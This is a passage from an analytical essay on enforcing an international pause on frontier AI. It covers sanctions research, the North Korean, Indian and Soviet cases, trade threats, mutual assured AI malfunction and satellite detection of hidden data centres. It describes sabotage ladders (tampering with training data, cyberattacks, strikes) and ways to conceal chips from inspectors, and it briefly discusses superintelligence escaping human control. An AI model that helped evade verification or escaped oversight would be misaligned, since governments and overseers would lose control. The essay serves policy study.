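Robert Pape, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, thought even the average was far too high. In "Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work" (1997), he re-examined the 40 successes that the second edition had found among 115 cases. He attributed 18 to the direct or indirect use of force, found no evidence in 8 that the target had conceded, classed 6 as trade disputes rather than sanctions, and considered 3 impossible to judge. That left 5 successes, fewer than one case in twenty.

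Elliott replied in 1998 that Pape had changed the test by asking whether sanctions could achieve a major political goal without force, while she and her colleagues had asked whether sanctions contributed to achieving one. A target that yields to an embargo and a threatened invasion may be responding to both. The political scientist David Baldwin also objected, in "The Sanctions Debate and the Logic of Choice" (1999/2000), that a low success rate does not make sanctions a bad choice unless some alternative would do better without unacceptable drawbacks. Both points are reasonable, but they do little to show that sanctions would work against a great power. If sanctions usually need the threat of force behind them, they are much weaker against a country that nobody dares to attack.

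The record of past sanctions may understate how well economic coercion works, because a threat that succeeds never leads to sanctions. A list made up mostly of imposed sanctions therefore contains many targets that had already decided to resist. In "The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion" (2003), Daniel Drezner found that many American attempts at economic coercion ended before any sanctions took effect, and that these produced larger concessions than the attempts that went as far as sanctions. A penalty that every member of a pause knew about in advance might therefore deter better than the historical average suggests.

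Drezner's earlier book, *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), is less encouraging. He argued that governments sanction adversaries more readily than friends but get less from them, because an adversary fears that conceding now will weaken it in the next dispute. China and the United States, the likely defectors, expect many more disputes with each other, so both have this reason to resist. The Hufbauer data also consist mainly of large economies sanctioning much smaller ones. In one of the successes, American and Canadian pressure led South Korea to give up a nuclear reprocessing plant in the 1970s, but South Korea relied on American troops for its defence. Neither China nor the United States relies on the other for anything similar.

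The closest case to a great power under full sanctions is Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Within days, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, and they soon banned exports of advanced technology. In April, the International Monetary Fund predicted that the Russian economy would shrink by 8.5% that year, but it shrank by 1 or 2% and grew again in 2023, partly because China and India bought the oil that Europe had stopped buying. Russia was still fighting in Ukraine three years after the invasion.

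Even the predicted loss would have been tiny compared with the penalty needed to deter the defector at even odds, which is half the value of a controlled superintelligence. No sanctions have hurt a great power nearly that much.

Sanctions might hurt China more than they hurt Russia, because China's economy depends on manufacturing for export. McFaul, in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, considers China more dependent on the world economy than the United States is on China. But he estimates that a sharp economic separation would cost American companies over $1 trillion in sales over a decade, and he does not expect developing countries that rely on Chinese goods and loans to choose a side.

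### North Korea, India and the Soviet Union

North Korea first announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993 but suspended the withdrawal before it took effect. In 1994, while the United States was seeking UN sanctions, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel and reactors. Robert Gallucci, the US negotiator, says sanctions were instrumental in securing the freeze, according to Roberts. The threat of sanctions came with an attractive offer, so it is hard to know how much the threat achieved by itself.

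North Korea announced its second withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 January 2003. The International Atomic Energy Agency reported it to the Security Council in February, but China, North Korea's main supplier of food and fuel, opposed even a formal condemnation. In September 2005 the US Treasury accused Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, of laundering North Korean money, and about $25 million of the country's funds were soon frozen. The freeze hurt North Korea quickly, and it boycotted nuclear talks in response. It tested a nuclear bomb on 9 October 2006. The Council imposed its first broad sanctions on the country five days later, 45 months after the withdrawal, and in 2007 the United States helped return the frozen money as part of a deal to close a reactor.

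Although North Korea announced its violation, the enforcers took nearly four years to agree on serious penalties, and by then it had a nuclear weapon. An AI defector might need only four months to go from violation to a finished model, so it could finish before the enforcers had agreed on a first resolution.

Penalties can fade within months, as American sanctions on India did in 1998. India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its five nuclear tests that May did not violate it, but American law required sanctions on any country that newly tested nuclear weapons. The United States cut off aid, military sales and government credit. Pakistan, a large buyer of American wheat, held its own tests later in May and became subject to the same law. In July, Congress exempted agricultural credits before American farmers lost their sales, and President Clinton waived other restrictions in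 the autumn.

On 22 September 2001, President Bush lifted most of the remaining sanctions on India and Pakistan because he wanted their help against terrorism after the September 11 attacks. India had kept its nuclear weapons, and four years later the United States offered it civilian nuclear cooperation. The United States had found something it wanted more than to punish India, which was close to what Iklé had predicted.

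American chip controls on China have similarly softened, though China has not promised to restrain its AI. In August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume selling certain AI chips there in exchange for 15% of the revenue (Bauerle Danzman, *A Strategy of Extraction*, 2026). That December it agreed to sales of the more capable H200. Esposito and Sergi report that the conditions included a 25% tariff and a cap at half of Nvidia's domestic sales. The Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes Washington as still choosing between deals with China and strict enforcement. A potential defector that has watched this would expect a penalty to shrink over time, especially if success made it a more valuable partner.

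The Soviet biological weapons programme escaped punishment because the Biological Weapons Convention provided no inspectors and any complaint would have gone to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. Moscow signed the convention in 1972 and within two years had set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States raised its suspicions in 1980, but Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

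A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. The British and American governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it in private, partly because they did not want to wreck a relationship that was ending the Cold War. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had violated the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union had cheated for nearly twenty years without facing a serious penalty.

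Unproven accusations can make later ones easier to dismiss. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins, known as "Yellow Rain", in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Roberts writes that the administration's failure to prove this led many friendly governments to distrust American evidence. He also suspects that some found it more convenient to question the evidence than to help punish anyone. Members of an AI pause could likewise question evidence of a violation to avoid losing Chinese or American trade.

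All three programmes left time for a late response. North Korea's first test was small, and sanctions could still slow its later work. India remained open to pressure after it had the bomb. An AI defector might finish its project in months and then be strong enough to ignore any later response.

Sanctions could also have less time to work as the pause goes on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in which both countries comply but keep adding computing power. A follower that started cheating at the beginning would need 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen level. If it started after two years, it would need 5.74 months, even though the gap in capability had not changed. These figures depend on how quickly computing power grows in the model. If actual growth is similar, sanctions that would have been fast enough in the first year could be too slow by the third.

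### Using trade to obtain a deal

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib propose threatening trade restrictions before any agreement exists. They argue that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that keeps it permanently in second place, and conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Throttling here means restricting trade without necessarily cutting it off.

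This kind of threat has some advantages over an embargo. The United States could start with a few products, add more if talks failed, and remove the restrictions once China signed. A small first step would hurt the United States less than a total break, so China would be more likely to believe the threat. Because the deal would bind American companies as well, Chinese leaders could accept it without agreeing to stay behind.

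Getting a deal this way would still be compellence, the harder of Schelling's two tasks. Beijing would have to change course under visible pressure, and it is already suspicious of American proposals. In September 2026 the state-run newspaper *Global Times* dismissed Amodei's plan for a slowdown, which includes keeping chip restrictions on China, as a "Cold War playbook" for AI (The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026)). Beijing might be more receptive to an offer of equal limits, but it could still see the offer as containment if it came with a trade threat.

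The 2025 trade dispute also casts doubt on American leverage. Trump's tariffs led to retaliation and then a truce. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* warned that his repeated 90-day tariff pauses were losing their credibility as leverage, at a time when Washington was also asking China to end a boycott of American soybeans. Posen acknowledges that a tit-for-tat conflict would damage China too, and he thinks Beijing has little interest in one. The threat therefore has some force, but it is much less certain that it would change China's AI policy, and nothing in the 2025 dispute shows that it would.

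Trade threats are better suited to deterrence, which is what keeping a country in a deal would require. The members could agree on a schedule of restrictions in advance, begin them when inspectors lost access to a site, without waiting for proof of a forbidden run, and lift each one when access returned. This would avoid some of the delay that helped North Korea, but the restrictions would take just as long to do economic harm once they began, and a government four months from a superintelligence might accept four months of falling exports. Restrictions might be useful in an agreement that already made a defector very unlikely to succeed, since a modest penalty would then be enough to deter it, but they would be a poor substitute for such an agreement.

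The same threat must also work if the United States defects. China is the obvious country to make it, and American officials already know that it can. Evan Medeiros, a former White House official for Asia, said on the Trivium China Podcast episode *Nobody Knows Where the Line Is, and That's the Problem* that Beijing prefers to use chokepoints tied to US national security rather than measures against the wider economy. China could withhold the magnets used in missiles and fighter aircraft while leaving most consumer trade alone.

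But a shortage of magnets would not stop a training run on chips that American companies had already installed. It would hurt car makers and the armed forces, which would have to persuade the president that the AI project was not worth the harm. A president who shared Bessent's view of the AI race would be hard to persuade.

Some American allies have more direct power over AI. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, the Netherlands has the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits, and South Korea makes much of the memory. If they stopped supplying the United States, American AI companies would soon struggle to expand. But all three rely on American military protection, Taiwan most of all, so Chinese leaders would be unwise to count on them to punish the United States.

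For now, the United States and China can each hurt the other through trade restrictions, and both know it. Three days before its one-year suspension of bans on certain mineral exports was due to expire, China extended the suspension but kept the licensing system that would let it restrict supplies again at short notice. Mukherjee, in *How the US and China are pursuing policies that may ultimately undermine their own leverage*, cites the economists Fabio Natalucci and Alessandro Rebucci, who compare this balance to mutually assured destruction and warn that it could suddenly break down. Even if it doesn't, it will probably weaken, because the United States is paying for new sources of rare earths and China for its own chip industry. A pause meant to last five or ten years could therefore outlast the dependence that makes trade threats effective.

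### Resuming development in reply

Reciprocal withdrawal, the threat to resume AI development if the other side does, is simpler than sanctions. The injured state can carry it out without a Security Council vote, help from allies, or an attack. It would also have its own reasons to do so, since staying in the pause alone might mean losing to the defector. American and Chinese companies would need little encouragement to resume. Targets doubt sanctions threats because the punisher has to accept a loss for the sake of the agreement, but reciprocal withdrawal would not require that sacrifice.

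It also removes part of what the defector hoped to gain. In the payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute to a supporter of racing, an instant reply would reduce the defector's payoff from 4 to 2, below the 3 it had under the pause. Real replies take time, so the defector keeps some of its head start. If these numbers are treated as amounts, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not intend, defecting is better than keeping the pause when the head start preserves more than half of the gap between 4 and 2.

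A defector could prepare in advance to restart AI development before its rival. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers agreements enforced by devices built into AI chips. A state that had secretly worked out how to bypass the devices could restart at once, while its rival might need time to free its own chips from the same restrictions. In that case, the rival would be worse off than if there had been no treaty.

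Members could reduce a defector's head start by keeping chips, staff and plans ready to resume AI development at short notice. But these preparations would also shorten the time members needed to break out of the pause themselves. To the other side, they would look much like preparations to cheat, and a frightened government might respond by trying to get ready first.

Carrying out a threat to resume development creates a larger problem, because the defector and its rival would then both be rushing to build dangerous systems. If the members were right about the risks when they agreed to pause, this penalty would bring back the danger the agreement was meant to prevent, for the countries that complied as well as the one that cheated. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty whose first responses are diplomacy and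 economic sanctions, recognises that leaders might have to weigh the chance that a covert project succeeds against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building a superintelligence themselves.

*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably be worried enough to enforce restraint on others. This is plausible for sanctions and perhaps for force, but less so for reciprocal withdrawal, because the more a government fears superintelligence, the less it should want to start building it. Fear of the rival may still outweigh fear of the technology, as it does in Katzke and Futerman's example.

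A limited reply might avoid the worst of this. If a defector trained a model slightly above the ceiling, the others could raise their own limit by the same amount and offer to lower it again once inspectors confirmed that the defector had deleted the model. That could discourage small violations. But confirming the deletion would be very hard, because a copy fits on ordinary storage devices, and the engineers would still know what they learned from training the model. After two or three such exchanges, both sides would be well above the original ceiling.

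## Mutual assured AI malfunction

The members of a pause could also respond to a violation by sabotaging the defector's project, without building the forbidden system themselves. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), rivals hold a standing threat of such sabotage over each other. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March and revised in April. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research non-profit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies. The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

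The proposal starts with a state whose rival is about to build superintelligence. The rival could use the system to dominate everyone else, or it could lose control of the system, which could then threaten every country, including the one that built it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* concludes that other states would probably threaten or carry out sabotage, because both outcomes endanger those states.

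In the payoff formula, the defector weighs a prize against a catastrophe, so a low risk of catastrophe makes it more willing to proceed. Its rivals expect to lose either way, because the defector would control even a safe superintelligence. Evidence that the project was safe would therefore do little to reassure them.

States fear a rival's AI system even if it is controlled, because it could give the rival what Hendrycks and colleagues call "superweapons", such as a missile defence that could stop a nuclear attack or a cyberweapon that could wreck a country's infrastructure. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) think that the pace of invention matters more than any one weapon. A state with superhuman AI scientists could keep fielding new weapons before anyone else could counter the last one.

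Both dangers would grow during an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems, rather than assisting human researchers as they do now. A recursion might turn a lead of a few months into one that no rival could close. It would also leave people with little oversight of systems designing their own successors.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary halt. They argue that armed forces would be reluctant to give up some of the abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking. Without a way to verify the agreement, each side would suspect the other of working in secret and would carry on. They also expect states to break a treaty that is not backed by the threat of force. These objections are much weaker against a pause with inspections and penalties. Hendrycks and colleagues are equally sceptical of an American crash programme to build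 superintelligence first, because China would notice it and try to stop it.

### From espionage to missile strikes

The escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* begins with spying, through which a state learns what its rival is building and where. Covert sabotage comes next. Blackmailed employees might tamper with training data, or hackers might degrade a training run so that the finished model underperforms. If this failed, the state could openly use cyberattacks to disable a data centre's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes on data centres are a later step, though probably an unnecessary one according to the paper. In an extreme case, the state could threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing what states could do, not advocating attacks.

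Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes a harsher escalation ladder, which includes assassinations of leading researchers, nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure, and nuclear explosions high above the United States, whose electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics across the continent. He thinks China is much less likely to use the more severe methods.

The paper recommends several ways to keep such a regime stable. Each side should know the escalation ladder, so that it does not mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. States should improve their cyberweapons to make missile strikes less necessary, and build large data centres far from cities in case strikes happen anyway. They should keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless governments. Inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is following the rules, would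 help them tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs chatbots.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should not harden their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. Delaney concludes from this that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not want the laboratories to adopt the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals need to see into the projects and be able to disrupt them. But *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends that developers guard model weights like classified intelligence, so that terrorists cannot steal them. If Anthropic protects its weights better, Chinese sabotage will also become harder. A laboratory could keep out criminals while leaving an opening for the best foreign spies, but that would be an odd goal.

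Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry that projects could become very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage. The whole regime would then depend on threats to fire missiles, which they call dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes the situation of the leading AI powers. They think governments need to recognise this situation but do not need a treaty. Barnett and Scher agree that a regime based on threats of sabotage may be the default, if each side can see enough of the other's work and can disrupt it.

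The evidence for this claim is mostly about what states are able to do. Hendrycks and Khoja point to lax security at most laboratories, fragile chip supply chains, and data centres that are too large and hot to bury easily. A threat also has to be taken into account by the other side, and they concede that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation. One reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, crediting the journalist Robert Wright, asked why there had apparently been no sabotage of American projects if sabotage was already rational. Perhaps it was too subtle to notice, or foreign governments thought spying would let them keep up. They may also have doubted that superintelligence was near, in which case MAIM was not yet deterring anyone.

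### The argument in four premises

Reduced to its essentials, the case for MAIM runs as follows:

1. A rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival.
2. The state will see it coming.
3. The state can disable the project at an acceptable cost.
4. The rival believes that the state will do so.

If all four are true, a rational rival will not try to gain dominance, because it expects to fail. Critics dispute every step. A recursion might be too fast or too well hidden to detect in time, scattered or buried computers might survive an attack, and a nuclear-armed rival might not believe the threat.

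Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, uses three premises. For simplicity, he makes the United States the leader and China the saboteur. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he sees a 60% chance that China will delay American AI development by at least six months through sabotage or attack. If that happens, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three premises hold.

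He describes the 25% as the chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more. By his own definitions, that chance is 42% (70% of 60%), because the second premise already includes the delay. The 25% is the chance that the delay happens and the United States also gives up. The other 17% is the worst case for an enforcer, in which China has attacked and the American project continues.

The two versions also define success differently. In the four-premise version, the threat works without an attack. In Delaney's version, China can attack first and the United States can stop afterwards, which is compellence, not deterrence. He notes that a government expecting this outcome might decide not to race, or at least not to race visibly. That possibility is the most useful to a pause, but his percentages do not measure it separately.

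Delaney treats the United States as a single decision-maker, although private companies now make many of the important decisions. He expects the US government to take charge if China starts attacking data centres. He suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, because it has little hope of catching up in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country in Russia's position might prefer open war if it could neither disrupt its rivals nor steal their models.

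### Would a rival's superintelligence threaten a state's survival?

American officials sometimes talk as if they accept this premise, and Bessent's remark about the AI race came close to stating it. Chinese leaders' views are less clear. Hendrycks and Khoja say that many American national-security analysts understand the danger and that we should assume their Chinese counterparts do too. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more likely than Americans to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. China could therefore follow American projects closely and still misjudge where they were heading. Delaney's 70% estimate depends on Chinese awareness growing a great deal in the next few years.

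Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that the premise is true, whatever governments believe. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace made this case in *Foreign Affairs* and, in March 2026, on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit. As long as China can destroy American cities after absorbing an attack, they argue, the United States cannot dictate terms on anything China's leaders consider vital. The United States and South Korea together have an economy about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet they have very little power over it.

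An AI leader that wanted to escape this limit would have to destroy all the other side's weapons at once, cut off the commanders who could order retaliation, or shoot down whatever survived. Submarines make the first option extremely hard, because they are difficult to find and a single one could carry 200 warheads. Seawater blocks radar, so searchers depend mostly on sound, and modern nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors, but the defender could jam the sensors or mislead them with recordings of submarines.

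Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks that they move between hiding places. Winter-Levy thinks finding these trucks is a task better suited to AI, because the United States probably has far more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process. But a defender can respond cheaply with netting, decoys and faster trucks.

Missile defence has to find warheads flying at 20 times the speed of sound, tell them from decoys and hit them in under 30 minutes. Winter-Levy cites an estimate that an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's, would cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years. He thinks AI is most likely to help an attacker through hacking, which could delay the order to retaliate. Even if the order were delayed, some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, and British submarines carry a letter with the prime minister's instructions for what to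 do if the government has been destroyed.

The attacker could not rehearse any of this against the real targets. A president would have to risk American cities on the claim that an AI system had found every weapon. Winter-Levy and Lalwani concede, however, that if AI improved faster than other states could adapt, a successful first strike might briefly become possible. The other side might not notice, because better analysis of data that the United States already collects would leave no visible trace.

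Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation argues the opposite in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). Pimpale argues that the cost of countering nuclear forces has protected them more than physical limits have, and that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. The country leading in AI could then afford enough radar satellites and underwater drones to track submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles would allow smaller warheads, so a disarming strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which could weaken the taboo against launching one.

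Pimpale's figures do not quite support this. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and administration account for roughly 50% to 70% of spending. If AI did all that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall would also require eliminating most of the manufacturing cost. Pimpale expects some of that cost to disappear, because the price of many components mainly reflects research and testing. In his main example, AI cuts the cost of an interceptor from $10 million to $100,000, while the missile it stops costs $1 million. That is a hundredfold fall, and a tenfold one would only make the two costs equal. He also assumes that the laggard's costs do not fall, which would be surprising if it remained as close behind as China is now. His scenario would be more plausible if recursive self-improvement greatly widened the gap.

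Winter-Levy and Lalwani therefore have the stronger case as long as AI progress is fairly gradual. Neither side can confidently say much about a recursion. But a government doesn't need to be certain before it acts, and Pimpale warns that sabotage would work only if it came before the leader had the AI systems it needed. A small chance of losing its nuclear deterrent might be enough to persuade China to hack an American training run. China would need to be much surer of that danger to justify firing missiles at the United States, especially if its leaders still trusted their submarines and truck-mounted missiles.

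Nuclear weapons offer no such protection against a superintelligence that has escaped control. A state that feared losing control most would have as much reason to stop its own project as its rival's, so it would have good reason to join a pause. It could also accept an American promise not to dominate China and still want the American project shut down.

Some analysts at the RAND Corporation would rather weaken the belief that the winner of an AI race will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, trace the dangers of an all-out race to this belief and propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, favours mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. If states expected to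 survive coming second, fewer would risk a war to avoid it. However, resilient AI infrastructure is harder to sabotage, so this approach removes some of the vulnerability on which MAIM depends.

### How MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction

Both regimes need each side to leave something it values exposed to the other. Otherwise they have less in common than their names suggest.

| | MAD | MAIM |
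|---|---|---|
| What a state threatens to do | Destroy the attacker's society | Disable the rival's AI project |
| When it acts | After a nuclear attack | Before the rival finishes the system |
| What it needs | Weapons that survive the attack | Knowledge of the project and a way into it |
| What sets it off | An unmistakable event | A judgement that a project has become too dangerous |
| Whether it matters who did it | Yes, since the victim has to know whom to strike | Less, since anonymous sabotage also stops a project |
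| If deterrence fails | Ruin for both countries | A delayed project, and perhaps a war |
| How long it has to last | Indefinitely | Some years, until states agree on something more stable |

An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point says that strategists worried about AI can learn much from Cold War thinking if they read it critically. Hendrycks and Khoja say they drew the Cold War parallel mainly to explain the idea, and they reject criticism that judges MAIM by the standards of retaliation. That is reasonable, but it makes the long record of nuclear peace weak evidence about whether MAIM would work. They suggest a closer comparison with American action to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

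MAIM is closer to Snyder's deterrence by denial than to punishment but, unlike ordinary denial, it works only if a government chooses to carry out the sabotage at the time. A locked data centre or a minefield obstructs an intruder without any such decision. This is a weakness because the target has to guess what that government will want to do, as it would with a threat of punishment.

In the payoff formula, MAD makes the penalty P enormous, while MAIM mainly lowers s, the chance that the project finishes. In the earlier example, an attempt with a 10% chance of finishing was still worth 8, so a government with no other downsides to consider would try it.

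Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a similar objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They argue, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state loses about as much by halting its programme as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well keep going and hope that the sabotage fails.

A failed attempt therefore has to carry an extra penalty, but at those odds a penalty of 10 was enough. The government that feared its rival was cheating, and would be just as exposed after failing, would have to face a penalty of 15, compared with 75 at even odds. The wasted hardware might account for part of this penalty and modest sanctions for the rest. MAIM and economic penalties could work much better together than either would alone, provided that sabotage can push the odds of success that low.

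Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could help even against a state that refused to stop. Threats to sabotage a recursion might steer the state towards slower and less risky methods. If it protected its project instead, it would have less money for research. Refusing inspections and continuing through several rounds of sabotage would also reveal its intentions, which might help its rivals justify stronger action. These effects might slow a determined defector, but a state that protected its project successfully would be harder to stop by the time its intentions were clear.

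### What MAIM would leave alone

A pause forbids everyone to cross a set limit. MAIM targets bids for dominance, which depend on who is building the system and how far ahead the builder might get. Both apply when one state secretly starts recursive AI self-improvement, but they treat several other cases differently.

| Case | Under a pause | Under MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| A member secretly starts a recursion | Forbidden | Likely target |
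| The United States and China slowly build stronger systems together | Forbidden above the limit | Tolerated by both, though perhaps not by Russia |
| Both advance separately at about the same pace | Forbidden above the limit | Probably tolerated |
| A laggard trains a model above the limit but still trails the leader | Forbidden | Probably tolerated |
| A state that never joined bids for dominance | Not bound by the agreement | Likely target |

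Hendrycks and colleagues' conclusion leaves room for an eventual recursion that proceeds slowly under human supervision. Delaney similarly reads them as recommending that the United States and China improve their systems slowly and safely together, while each keeps the ability to disable the other's project. Supporters of a pause who think that nobody knows how to control superintelligence would still consider this managed advance reckless.

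Barnett and Scher describe a stricter version in which threats of sabotage keep AI capabilities low. A state worried about losing control of AI might enforce something like this, but a state worried only about a rival's dominance would have no reason to object to a dangerous system if the two states shared it or if it left them evenly matched.

MAIM also doesn't require the enforcer to stop its own AI development. A state in a race might sabotage its rival simply to get ahead, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect mutual deterrence to slow both sides, because each has to avoid provoking the other. Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China attacked American projects while racing ahead with its own. He is more hopeful that the United States would accept a joint slowdown, and he expects that China would be willing to offer one if it were worried enough to use sabotage.

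Because it is unclear what counts as a bid for dominance, the leader could expand in small steps, none of them alarming enough to provoke an attack. A pause with a numerical limit at least makes it clear when a member has gone too far. The two regimes could also be combined, with the pause providing the limit and the inspectors, and its members treating sabotage as one of the penalties for exceeding the limit.

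### From threats to an agreement

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary governments will not accept a halt unless they can detect violations and stop them. In their view, MAIM would give governments the means to do both and a reason to talk. A state that fears sabotage can reduce the danger by letting inspectors confirm that its data centres are doing harmless work, and checks on the location of chips could gradually replace some of the spying. The simplest form of MAIM requires no treaty, but its proponents say the more stable forms include verification and enforcement.

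Hendrycks and Khoja also answer the charge that MAIM would create the conflict it is meant to prevent. Rehman and colleagues call a threat to sabotage AI development "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is a form of self-defence against a bid for dominance, which they consider the aggressive act. In their view, poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and an agreed escalation ladder and better information would reduce the danger. They expect norms to change once governments understand the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

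It is fair to compare MAIM with an unmanaged race, but the comparison is less helpful in choosing between MAIM and an enforced pause, which would also reduce the danger of a race and would start with rules both sides had accepted. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that governments will agree to such rules without first feeling threatened. They may be right, but they made the case in *AI Frontiers*, a magazine that Hendrycks edits and his organisation funds, and they cite no earlier agreement that came about this way.

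A state that expects sabotage may admit inspectors, or it may instead hide its chips, bury its data centres and spread its training across many sites. Delaney recommends such preparations to anyone who would rather see the United States race. He also thinks a MAIM regime will last for years only if each side can verify that the other is complying, since otherwise both will be tempted to break out first. If he is right, threats meant to bring about inspections would have to do so fairly soon.

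The Cold War offers some evidence that rivals can move from threats to inspections, but the shift took decades. The United States and the Soviet Union did not sign their first limits on long-range missiles until 1972, 23 years after the first Soviet nuclear test. They took another 15 years to agree on a treaty that let each inspect the other's missile sites.

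## Detecting a violation in time and agreeing what counts as one

Sanctions, sabotage and resumed development all depend on someone noticing a violation early enough to respond. The defector in the earlier example needs four months to finish a forbidden model. If the other members take a month to confirm a suspicion, a month to agree on a response and two weeks to prepare a cyberattack, they need their first warning within six weeks of the start. Sanctions that take a year to hurt would have to begin eight months before the violation. Members who rely on slow penalties therefore need a rule against preparations, such as gathering chips at an unregistered site.

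A would-be defector can make the same calculation. If it expects to stay hidden until the fourth month, even a severe threat will hardly deter it, because it will probably finish before anyone acts.

### What outsiders can see

A large AI data centre is hard to hide. Epoch AI recognises such sites in satellite images by their cooling equipment, backup generators and substations, and follows their construction over months or years. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined how well such methods work on smaller sites. They measured size in H100-equivalents, a common unit of computing power based on an Nvidia chip. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or chillers that look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 has cooling equipment that resembles a hospital's, and one with 100 fits entirely in a 12-metre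 container.

One automated classifier of satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Four sites is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better than a public tool. But these results apply only if nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide.

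How much such a site matters depends on the pause's limit for a single training run, and proposed limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The times below assume the chips run at 40% of their maximum speed.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 10 months |

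A hidden site could break the strictest cap within days, but it might not have a dangerous system by then. If training a dangerous system takes 10²⁷ operations, the other members would have eight years to find a site with 10,000 chips, or ten months if better training methods cut the requirement to a tenth.

Sales records reveal more than satellites about who owns the chips. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That is still ten times the number at the largest site in the table.

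Outsiders can know who owns a data center without knowing what happens inside it. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one site in Nebraska holds the equivalent of 199,000 H100s and uses 237 megawatts, but it marks the site's supposed user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative", even though the United States has public permits and a free press.

Changes in what researchers do may also point to a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the United States was working on an atomic bomb because American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, puts the number of researchers who matter to frontier AI in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for an intelligence agency to notice if hundreds dropped out of sight. Released models are weaker evidence, because a defector would keep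 its forbidden model private.

### What outsiders can hardly see

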